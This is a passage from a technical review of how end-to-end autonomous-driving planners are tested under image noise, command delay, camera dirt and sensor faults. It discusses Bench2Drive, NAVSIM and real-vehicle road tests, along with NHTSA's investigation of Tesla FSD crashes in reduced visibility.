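| TransFuser++ | 73.4 → 50.0 | 23.4 (32%) | 40 → 20% | 30 → 70% | 1.4 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 → 38.7 | 16.6 (30%) | 30 → 30% | 50 → 70% | −9.8 |
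| TCP-traj | 54.6 → 52.1 | 2.4 (4%) | 20 → 20% | 60 → 70% | 3.6 |

SparseDriveV2 ranks second among the planners on clean images but falls to second-worst under noise. With noise, it and DriveTransformer both score lower on this metric than the blind driver, which uses no camera images. The comparison is approximate because the blind driver's score comes from a different paper, which may have used another version of the benchmark.

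This test uses only ten routes. Fang and colleagues say that all their results average three runs, but every success and collision rate here is a multiple of 10%, as a single run of ten routes would give. Under perturbation, SparseDriveV2 collides on six more routes, and the other four planners collide on one to four more.

The subset may also be easier or harder than the full benchmark. UniAD scores 53.4 on these ten routes but 45.8 on all 220 in *Bridging Past and Future*, while TCP-traj scores 54.6 on the ten and 59.9 on the 220. Both differences are larger than the 2.4 points that TCP-traj loses under noise.

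The repair method of Fang and colleagues raises the Driving Score of all five planners, by 3.9 to 9.3 points. Three planners also collide on fewer routes, and the other two on the same number. These gains are more convincing than those on nuScenes, because here the method does not receive the human driver's path as a guide. But where several configurations were available, the paper reports the one with the highest Driving Score, which favours the method. TCP-traj's "recovery" of 160% means only that it lost 2.4 points and then gained 3.9.

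### Late commands

*RobustE2E* used an attack in its simulator runs, but delay is a more ordinary fault. *SWIFT* (2026) tested delay on Bench2Drive by applying its planner's commands 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds after the images they were based on. In the meantime, the car kept its previous steering, throttle and brake settings.

| Delay | Driving Score |
|---|---|
| 100 ms | 75.6 |
| 500 ms | 50.2 |
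| 1,000 ms | 11.3 |

There were 660 runs at each delay, three for each of the 220 routes. The success rate fell from 52.1% (344 runs) at 100 ms to 0.9% (6 runs) at 1,000 ms.

A delay can harm a car even if each plan would have been good when the planner made it. Say the car drifts to the right, and the planner steers left to correct it. With a late command, the car continues to steer left after it has already returned to the correct path, so it overshoots. In the simplest model of this, the planner corrects the offset $y$ at a rate $g$ per second, using information that is $d$ seconds old:

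$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -g\,y(t-d)$$

The car returns to its path without oscillating if $gd \le 1/e$, oscillates with shrinking offsets up to $gd = \pi/2$, and oscillates with growing offsets beyond that. At a correction rate of 2 per second, oscillation begins at a delay of 0.18 seconds and becomes unstable at 0.79 seconds. Real cars and planners are more complicated, but the model shows how a delay that produces only a moderate position error in open loop can lead to a crash in closed loop.

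*SWIFT* concludes that closed-loop driving requires a latency of about 100 ms. Its results show that 500 ms is too slow for the planner it tested, but it did not test latencies between 100 and 500 ms, so the acceptable limit could be well above 100 ms. A planner that predicts where the car will be when the command arrives might also tolerate more delay.

### NAVSIM: a four-second plan that never changes

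NAVSIM lies between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. The planner receives a recorded scene and produces one four-second plan. A simulated car follows this plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the benchmark checks whether the car hits something or leaves the road. The planner gets no feedback from the simulation, so it can't correct an error or make it worse.

The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) for one plan is

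$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+5\,\mathrm{EP}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps a safe time margin to a collision, EP its progress along the route, and C its comfort. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and the benchmark reports the average over all scenes, multiplied by 100. A plan that leaves the road scores zero even if it is comfortable.

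The extended version (EPDMS), used in NAVSIM v2, adds driving in the correct direction (DDC), obeying traffic lights (TLC) and keeping to the lane (LK). It also divides comfort into two parts, one that takes account of the car's recent motion (HC) and one that compares successive plans (EC):

$$\mathrm{EPDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\mathrm{DDC}\cdot\mathrm{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+5\,\mathrm{EP}+2\,\mathrm{LK}+2\,\mathrm{HC}+2\,\mathrm{EC}}{16}$$

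NAVSIM v2 also waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene.

In the second stage of NAVSIM v2's hard test set, the planner starts from altered positions and sees synthetic images, which partly tests whether it can recover from an error. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the combination "pseudo closed-loop" but lists NAVSIM among the open-loop benchmarks. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also point out that the planner never revises a plan while the car is following it.

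The benchmark multiplies the scores of the two stages, so if dirt on the camera lowers each stage's score by 10%, the final score falls by 19%. The same damage would therefore cause a smaller percentage drop on a single-stage test.

### NAVSIM under noise and dirt

Fang and colleagues tested seven planners on the first version of NAVSIM with the same severe noise, averaging three runs.

| Planner | PDMS, clean → noise | Drop | Collision score (NC) | Road score (DAC) |
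|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLA-W0 | 87.1 → 86.1 | 1.0 | 98.4 → 98.6 | 95.3 → 93.4 |
| GoalFlow | 91.4 → 88.1 | 3.3 | 98.4 → 97.9 | 98.3 → 96.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.0 → 78.1 | 9.9 | 99.2 → 90.4 | 96.1 → 94.8 |
| DriveLaW | 89.0 → 79.1 | 9.9 | 99.0 → 95.7 | 95.0 → 91.8 |
| WoTE | 89.9 → 79.7 | 10.2 | 99.4 → 95.7 | 96.2 → 93.3 |
| MeanFuser | 89.0 → 75.5 | 13.5 | 98.3 → 92.1 | 97.4 → 90.8 |
| LTF | 88.8 → 75.3 | 13.5 | 98.3 → 93.0 | 97.1 → 89.5 |

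All seven planners have clean scores between 87 and 92, so ranking them by points lost or by percentage lost gives nearly the same order. DiffusionDrive and DriveLaW both lose 9.9 points overall, but DiffusionDrive's collision score falls by more than twice as much as DriveLaW's, while DriveLaW leaves the road more often.

DriveVLA-W0 loses only one point, but without a blank-image test it is unclear how much it relies on its cameras in these scenes.

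The repair method adds only 0.2 to 0.8 points on NAVSIM, partly because the benchmark allows it a single adjustment before each plan. The paper's mean recovery of 9.3% includes a 30% recovery for DriveVLA-W0, which regained 0.3 points.

Dirt in camera images can lower a planner's score more than noise can. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) added overlays of fingerprints, frost and mud, captured with a real camera, to the images of the hard NAVSIM v2 test. It compared the GTRS-Dense planner with and without the PriorEye module, which supplies stored street-level photographs of about the next 100 m of the route. The table gives one EPDMS value per condition, with the drop in points and per cent.

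| Images | GTRS-Dense | With PriorEye |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Mild mud | 42.3 (−2.6, 6%) | 47.9 (−0.7, 1%) |
| Handprints | 40.3 (−4.6, 10%) | 45.4 (−3.2, 7%) |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 (−4.9, 11%) | 45.1 (−3.5, 7%) |
| Frost | 34.6 (−10.3, 23%) | 38.1 (−10.5, 22%) |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 (−23.9, 53%) | 32.8 (−15.8, 32%) |

PriorEye helps in every condition, and most in heavy mud. Its average drop is 13.9%, compared with 20.6% for the original planner. Excluding heavy mud, the averages are 9.2% and 12.5%.

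The stored photographs can also be wrong. When Yeon and colleagues replaced them with photographs and positions from 500 m away, the score on clean camera images fell from 48.6 to 45.4, still slightly above the 44.9 of the planner without PriorEye. These results fit the finding by Löwens and colleagues that knowledge of the road layout can replace much of the camera's contribution on NAVSIM. They don't show that PriorEye helps when the mud hides a pedestrian.

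### Percentages of a bounded score

For scores where higher is better, a planner can't lose more points than it starts with. A 10% drop is 9 points for a planner that starts at 90 and 4 points for one that starts at 40.

Which planner is more robust can therefore depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a percentage. In the Bench2Drive test, SimLingo loses more points to noise than DriveTransformer (20.4 against 16.6) but a smaller percentage (23% against 30%). SimLingo scores higher with noise than DriveTransformer does without it. In frost, PriorEye slightly reduces the percentage loss but slightly increases the loss in points, so the frost results give clear evidence that the module makes the planner better, but not that it makes the planner more robust.

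One argument for reporting drops in Driving Score as percentages is that the score is a product. If noise adds one collision with a penalty factor of 0.6 to every route, every planner loses 40%, whether its score falls from 90 to 54 or from 40 to 24. If noise instead makes some planners stop halfway and others collide, neither percentage nor absolute drops are as easy to interpret.

The lower end of the scale is also misleading, since a planner's score seldom falls to zero. On NAVSIM v1, the planner that Löwens and colleagues tested without cameras still scored 72.9. LTF and MeanFuser scored about 75 under noise, not far above the planner without cameras, although their 15% drop sounds moderate.

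One way to allow for this is to compare the drop with the planner's lead over a blind driver. If $c$ is the clean score, $p$ the perturbed score and $s$ the blind driver's score, the share of the lead that the disturbance removes is

$$\frac{c-p}{c-s}$$

On the ten Bench2Drive routes, noise lowers TCP-traj's score by 4% and SimLingo's by 23%. But without noise, TCP-traj scores only 6 points higher than the blind driver. As a share of each planner's lead over the blind driver, the losses are much closer, at 40% for TCP-traj and 50% for SimLingo. This ratio accounts for how little a weak planner's score can fall before it reaches the blind driver's, but it becomes unstable as the lead approaches zero.

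High scores are also hard to interpret. In *ROSE-Drive* (2026), the AutoMoT planner scores 97.6 on a set of Bench2Drive routes under benchmark version 0.0.3 and 87.2 under version 0.0.4. On *Fail2Drive* (2026), a newer benchmark for closed-loop generalization, it scores 79.5. A score near 100 is weak evidence of how much margin a planner has, and comparing a clean score from one version with a perturbed score from another could show a ten-point loss that the perturbation didn't cause.

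### Unequal sensor damage and variation between runs

Real faults often affect one sensor more than another. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. They simulated eight camera faults, such as mud, blur and low light, and five lidar faults, such as a blocked sector. The fault stayed the same throughout each route.

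The paper's planner, VG-SAF, estimates how reliable each part of the camera and lidar data is and reduces the influence of the damaged parts. TransFuser also combines both sensors but does not estimate their reliability. A third planner gives the two sensors equal weight. The table shows the mean Driving Score and standard deviation over three runs.

| Planner | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
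|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 7.0 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

The comparison has no scores with undamaged sensors, so it shows which planner drives best with damaged sensors but not how much the damage lowers each planner's score. VG-SAF scores highest in all three conditions. It also trained on the same kinds of faults used in the tests, though the tests used different random draws and some included more severe faults than the training did.

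An intact second sensor does not necessarily help when the first is damaged. With a damaged camera and a working lidar, the equal-weights planner scores 14.7, while a planner with only the damaged camera scores 18.4. The difference is well within the spread of the runs, but there is no sign that the lidar helped. Testing a lidar-only planner in this condition would have helped show whether using a damaged camera is better than ignoring it.

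VG-SAF leads TransFuser by 10.5, 8.5 and 13.7 points. With three runs each and standard deviations of 5 to 7 points, the standard error of each lead is about 5 points. The largest lead is 2.6 standard errors, short of the roughly 2.8 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with so few runs. VG-SAF is probably better, since it leads in all three comparisons, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

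Some of this spread may come from different faults in different runs. Repeated runs of the same routes also don't measure how the planner would do on other routes. The interval methods used for collision rates work here too, with whole routes as the unit of resampling.

Tao and colleagues also report the two factors of the Driving Score separately. With a damaged camera, TransFuser completes 85% of the route distance on average, but it breaks rules or hits things often enough that the infraction penalty multiplies its score by 0.40. A planner could get a similar Driving Score by stopping after a third of every route without committing an infraction.

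### When the planner stops

Stopping may be the right response to dense fog, but common metrics score it very differently. Bench2Drive's comfort score divides each drive into one-second segments and measures the share in which acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning stay within limits. A stationary car satisfies every limit, so each segment it spends stopped counts as comfortable, whether or not it should have stopped.

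Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured eight planners on all 220 routes and found a correlation of 0.97 between comfort and time spent stationary. VAD and UniAD had the two highest comfort scores, but they also stood still for nearly half the time and had the two lowest Driving Scores.

Part of the problem was faulty code. The benchmark was coded for 10 measurements per second when there were 20, and it compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too high. As a result, moving cars almost always counted as uncomfortable. Correcting the code lowered the correlation only to 0.66. Measuring comfort per stretch of road instead of per second reduced it to 0.06.

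If fog made a planner stop more often, its original comfort score would probably rise. The corrected score could also rise if fog only made the planner slow down, because slower planners tend to score higher (the correlation between the corrected score and speed relative to traffic is −0.69). Comparisons of comfort in clear air and fog should therefore account for speed.

The main scores value a stop very differently:

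- **Driving Score:** A car that stops after 30% of a route without an infraction scores 30. With a penalty factor of 0.6, a car that hits two vehicles and finishes scores 36.
- **PDMS:** A car that is already stationary and stays there for four seconds gets nothing for progress but can get full marks for everything else, or 7/12, which is 58 points.
- **EPDMS:** The same plan can score 11/16, or 69 points, in a single stage.
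- **Success rate:** A stop before the end of the route counts as a failure, like a crash.

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), an early simulator study, injected 17 configurations of camera faults in CARLA and made 150 runs with each, plus 150 with clean images. A run failed if the car hit something or ran out of time, so the failure count alone, like the success rate, doesn't distinguish collisions from timeouts. The researchers ended each run at the first collision because they put safety ahead of distance travelled.

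Whether a stop should count as a failure depends on the conditions and on where the car stops. If the planner is supposed to handle light fog, stopping in it is a failure. In fog so dense that no camera could show a pedestrian in time, stopping may be the best outcome, provided the car isn't in a lane with fast traffic. The simulated fog must also affect the other cars. If it is added only to the planner's images, the other cars continue at clear-weather speeds, and stopping looks more obstructive than it would in real fog.

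No single number is enough to judge a planner under perturbation, so a test should report at least collisions, distance completed, and the number and location of stops. Reporting collisions per kilometre helps correct for unequal distances. A planner that stops after 100 m on every route may have no collisions, but that is very little evidence that it can drive safely.

### Do open-loop losses predict closed-loop losses?

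On clean input, open-loop error is a poor guide to closed-loop performance unless the planners differ enormously. *Bridging Past and Future* lists both measures on Bench2Drive:

| Planner | Open-loop L2 | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.71 m | 50.1 |
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 45.8 |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 42.4 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 62.4 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 64.2 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 40.7 |
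| TCP-traj | 1.70 m | 59.9 |
| AD-MLP | 3.64 m | 18.1 |

The correlation between L2 error and Driving Score is −0.73 across all eight planners, but this depends entirely on AD-MLP, the planner without cameras. Without it, the correlation is zero to one decimal place. TCP and TCP-traj have the same L2 error, but their closed-loop Driving Scores differ by 19 points.

The perturbation studies described here can't establish whether increases in open-loop error predict drops in closed-loop scores. Fang and colleagues come closest, since they applied the same type and severity of noise on nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. But none of the five planners in their Bench2Drive table appears in their nuScenes table, so the error increases on one can't be correlated with the score drops on the other.

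DiffusionDrive is the only planner in both the nuScenes and NAVSIM tables. On nuScenes, noise raised its L2 error by 35% and its collision rate by 0.21 percentage points. On NAVSIM, its collision score fell by 8.8 points. The benchmarks have different scenes, plan lengths and collision rules, so the results don't contradict each other, but the NAVSIM drop could not have been predicted from the nuScenes results.

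*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists prediction error alongside route completion and deviation from the path for each perturbation, the kind of pairing such a study needs. Bench2Drive would be convenient for studying many planners this way because it provides both an open-loop error and a Driving Score for similar simulated scenes. Researchers could also start each planner slightly off its path, with and without fog, and measure how quickly it returns. That would estimate the correction rate $g$ directly, which neither L2 error nor an ordinary collision rate can do.

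## Perturbation tests on real vehicles and reports from public roads

Tests with a real car avoid doubts about simulated images and steering, but each run takes time, so the tests are small. One study from July 2026 applied the same perturbations to recorded data and to a moving car, so we can check whether scores from recordings predict failures on the road. For the camera system, the scores predicted failures fairly well, with some serious misses. Crash reports from public roads cover far more driving, but the official documents on crashes in poor visibility lack the mileage needed to calculate how much poor visibility raises the risk.

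### One car on a 450-metre street

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* used a Volkswagen Passat fitted with cameras and lidar. The car drove at a fixed 20 km/h on a 450 m public street with three curves and no lane markings, junctions or pedestrian crossings. Parked cars partly blocked the right-hand lane.

The researchers tested two driving systems. The first is a small network, based on the 2016 DAVE-2 design, that turns each camera image into a steering command. It outputs no path and doesn't control speed, so it is much simpler than the planners in the earlier sections. Its training data came from 150 drives along the same street. The second system, Autoware Mini, groups lidar points into objects and uses a stored map to plan a path around them.

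There were 41 camera perturbations at five severity levels and 31 lidar perturbations at three, which makes 298 combinations. The study put them through three stages:

1. **Model alone.** The researchers altered a 128-second recording and compared each system's output with its own output on the unaltered recording. For the camera network this is the change in steering, a relative of plan deviation. For lidar it is mainly the share of detected objects that the system still detects.
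2. **Hardware in the loop.** They replayed the recording on the car's own computers and timed each perturbation. One that took longer than 33 milliseconds per image or 200 per lidar scan was too slow for live use.
3. **Vehicle in the loop.** They altered the live sensor data while the car drove.

The study reports more than 740 test executions, but only 119 are road runs with artificial perturbations and another 30 are road runs in real weather and dirt. Driving the full street at 20 km/h takes 81 seconds, so these 149 runs total less than three and a half hours. Most of the "over 48 hours" of reported driving must have been something else, such as collecting training data.

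### Measuring failure when a person can step in

A collision rate from a road test is hard to interpret when a safety driver is in the car, because the driver can take over before contact. The recorded rate is the share of runs in which both the software and the driver failed. If the driver prevents 19 of 20 collisions, a perturbation that would have caused 20 appears to have caused one. Counting takeovers instead makes the result depend on how cautious the driver is.

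The Passat study records whether a run succeeded, how much of the route the car completed, and the type of failure. It also records cross-track error, which is the sideways distance from a band formed by three normal drives, and steering jitter, which is the average change between successive steering commands.

One failure type is "collision", defined as contact with a static obstacle such as a parked car. The results table marks 37 runs as collisions, 7 with cameras and 30 with lidar. The paper mentions no safety driver and doesn't explain how the researchers established contact. Because 37 actual impacts on a public street seem implausible, many of these were probably runs that someone stopped just before contact.

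The continuous measures can also mislead, because the study averages cross-track error over successful runs only. Artificial snowflakes made the camera system fail at four of five levels, yet they have the lowest cross-track error of any camera perturbation (0.35 m) because the average includes only the mildest run. RoboDriveBench's averages had the same problem when they left out frames without a path.

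### What failed at each stage

In tests of the model alone, snowflakes changed the camera network's steering the most. False colours, cut-out patches and a filter that blends in a second image also had large effects. The hardware stage then eliminated five camera perturbations, including fog and rain, and 11 lidar perturbations because they ran too slowly. One lidar snow simulation took 36 seconds per scan. The researchers had written faster approximations of snow, rain and fog for lidar, so those conditions stayed in the road test, but the camera system never drove in artificial fog or rain.

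On the road, the researchers started at the strongest level and moved down until the car finished the route. Fifteen of the 36 remaining camera perturbations and 16 of the 20 lidar perturbations caused a failure at some level. The table shows some of the camera results. The steering change is the mean squared difference over all levels, in squared radians of steering-wheel angle.

| Camera perturbation | Steering change, model alone | Strongest level completed on the road | Failure above that level |
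|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 1 | Erratic steering at the start |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 2 | Too little steering in a curve |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 5 | – |
| Histogram equalization (a contrast change) | 0.65 | 5 | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 2 | Too much steering |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 2 | Too much steering |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 4 | Too much steering |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 4 | Collision |
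| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 5 | – |

A car can complete a route and still drive poorly. Under histogram equalization, the car reached the end at the strongest level, but its steering jitter was the highest of all camera perturbations, about 2.5 times the jitter under Gaussian noise.

Most lidar failures were collisions. Six lidar perturbations caused a failure even at the weakest level, and some of these had hardly affected detection. Under impulse noise, for example, the system still found 96% of the objects on average, but it failed at all three levels. Randomly thinning the lidar points cut detection to 74%, but the car completed the route even at the strongest level. The researchers saw parked vehicles briefly vanish and reappear between scans, which an average detection rate does not show. They suggest that this flickering kept the planner from settling on a stable path.

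Processing delay might explain part of the lidar result. Adding Gaussian noise only to the points on detected objects took about 0.11 seconds per scan, during which the car travels 0.6 m. This perturbation also caused failures at every level. But removing patches of the scan took just as long and caused no failures, and impulse noise took only about a millisecond. A run with the same delay but unaltered data would help settle the question, as would a failure rate for the lidar system without any perturbation, which the results don't include.

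### Did the recordings predict the road failures?

The paper concludes that scores from recordings are only a limited guide. The rank correlation between steering change and failure on the road is 0.56 for the camera system, and the correlation between lost detections and failure is 0.40 for lidar.

The camera result looks better if each perturbation counts once. Of the 18 road-tested perturbations with the largest average steering change, 13 caused a failure at some level, compared with two of the 18 with the smallest. If you pick one perturbation that caused a failure and one that didn't, the first has the larger steering change about 85% of the time. Steering change is therefore useful for deciding what to test on the road first, but not for declaring a perturbation safe, because pixelation and the high-pass filter caused failures despite being in the group with the smallest changes.

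For lidar, 16 of the 20 perturbations caused a failure, so there is less difference in outcomes to predict. These were nine of the ten perturbations with the worst detection losses and seven of the other ten.

The paper also reports that the five worst camera settings on the recording and the five worst on the road have none in common. This means little because, with roughly one run per setting, a failure rate can only be 0 or 100%, so 36 camera settings tie for worst on the road. Which five make the list depends on how the ties are broken.

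The individual results are also uncertain because each setting had only one run. In the high-pass filter run, the vehicle collided after completing 96% of the route, and a second attempt might well have succeeded.

### Real mud, raindrops, glare and wet roads

The researchers then fine-tuned the camera network on one perturbed copy of each training image, with the type and level of perturbation chosen at random. They drove the original and the fine-tuned network three times each in normal conditions and in four difficult ones, alternating between the two so that conditions were similar for both.

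| Condition | Original: routes completed | Where its failed runs ended | Fine-tuned: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% of the route | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 43–60% | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 35–61% | 3 of 3 |

The difference in the difficult conditions, 12 completed routes against one, is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Fine-tuning also gave the network twice as many training images of the same street, and the study has no control network with the same amount of extra training on unaltered images. The fine-tuned network also stayed closer to the normal path in normal conditions (1.02 m against 1.18 m), so some of the benefit may be general. Its 12 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of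 about 20%.

The raindrop results show why real tests are worthwhile. The original network completed its route with artificial raindrops at the strongest level, then failed all three times with real ones. The comparison is loose because the runs with real raindrops were on different days and covered a longer stretch of the street. Still, someone relying only on the artificial test would have called the network robust to raindrops. A wet road is even harder to imitate by altering images because it changes both reflections and tyre grip.

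Testers can't set real conditions to a fixed severity, such as level 3, and repeat them. The study didn't measure how much mud was on the windscreen or how strong the glare was, so another team couldn't reproduce the test exactly. The failures also clustered at a few places, particularly in the middle of the route, where curves and parked cars left little room. On a straight, empty street, many of the same perturbations might have caused no failure. The test used one car at 20 km/h on a street without junctions, so its results don't indicate how well a modern planner would perform with crossing traffic in glare, or whether the same perturbations would be the worst ones at 50 km/h.

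### Tesla crashes in reduced visibility

The best-documented reports from public roads concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise it. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian.

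By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, still with one death, and NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) focuses on the part of FSD that is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes reviewed, it either missed the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. The investigation now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related.

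The analysis was still open in August 2026. Tesla's answers to a long list of questions were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September.

The increase from four crashes to nine does not show whether FSD became more dangerous, because the second count covers a longer period and more vehicles and includes crashes that the investigators found by looking for them. The second count is also probably incomplete, since Tesla described gaps in its data that the regulator thought could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA separately opened an audit (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened.

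NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began and visibility was reduced in a way the vehicle couldn't clear. It notes that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness, so crashes in these conditions, two of the most common perturbations, may not count.

### The missing miles

To calculate how much poor visibility raises the crash rate, you need four numbers. Let $x_p$ and $x_c$ be the crashes in poor and clear visibility, and $m_p$ and $m_c$ the miles driven with FSD in each. The ratio of the two crash rates is

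$$R = \frac{x_p/m_p}{x_c/m_c}$$

The investigation supplies only an approximate $x_p$. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 91 comparable crashes in clear visibility. The crash rate in poor visibility would then be 4.8 times the rate in clear visibility if 2% of the miles were driven in poor visibility, but only 0.4 times if 20% were. The number of vehicles can't replace the miles because it doesn't show how often their owners use FSD, or how often they use it in fog.

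In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. It asks for details only of crashes in reduced visibility. Complete answers to both requests would still not be enough to calculate $R$. NHTSA may not need $R$, because a warning that comes too late can be a safety defect even if the delay rarely matters.

Even with all four numbers, $R$ would measure the car and its driver together. A driver who takes over in time prevents a crash that would have counted against the software, as a safety driver does in a road test. Drivers may also switch FSD off in the thickest fog, so $m_p$ would mostly cover milder conditions.

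Another request in the letter is for the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility range or fog density where Tesla has measured it. This is closer to a perturbation test, because the distances would show in physical units how much fog shortens the system's detection range, without the need for mileage data.
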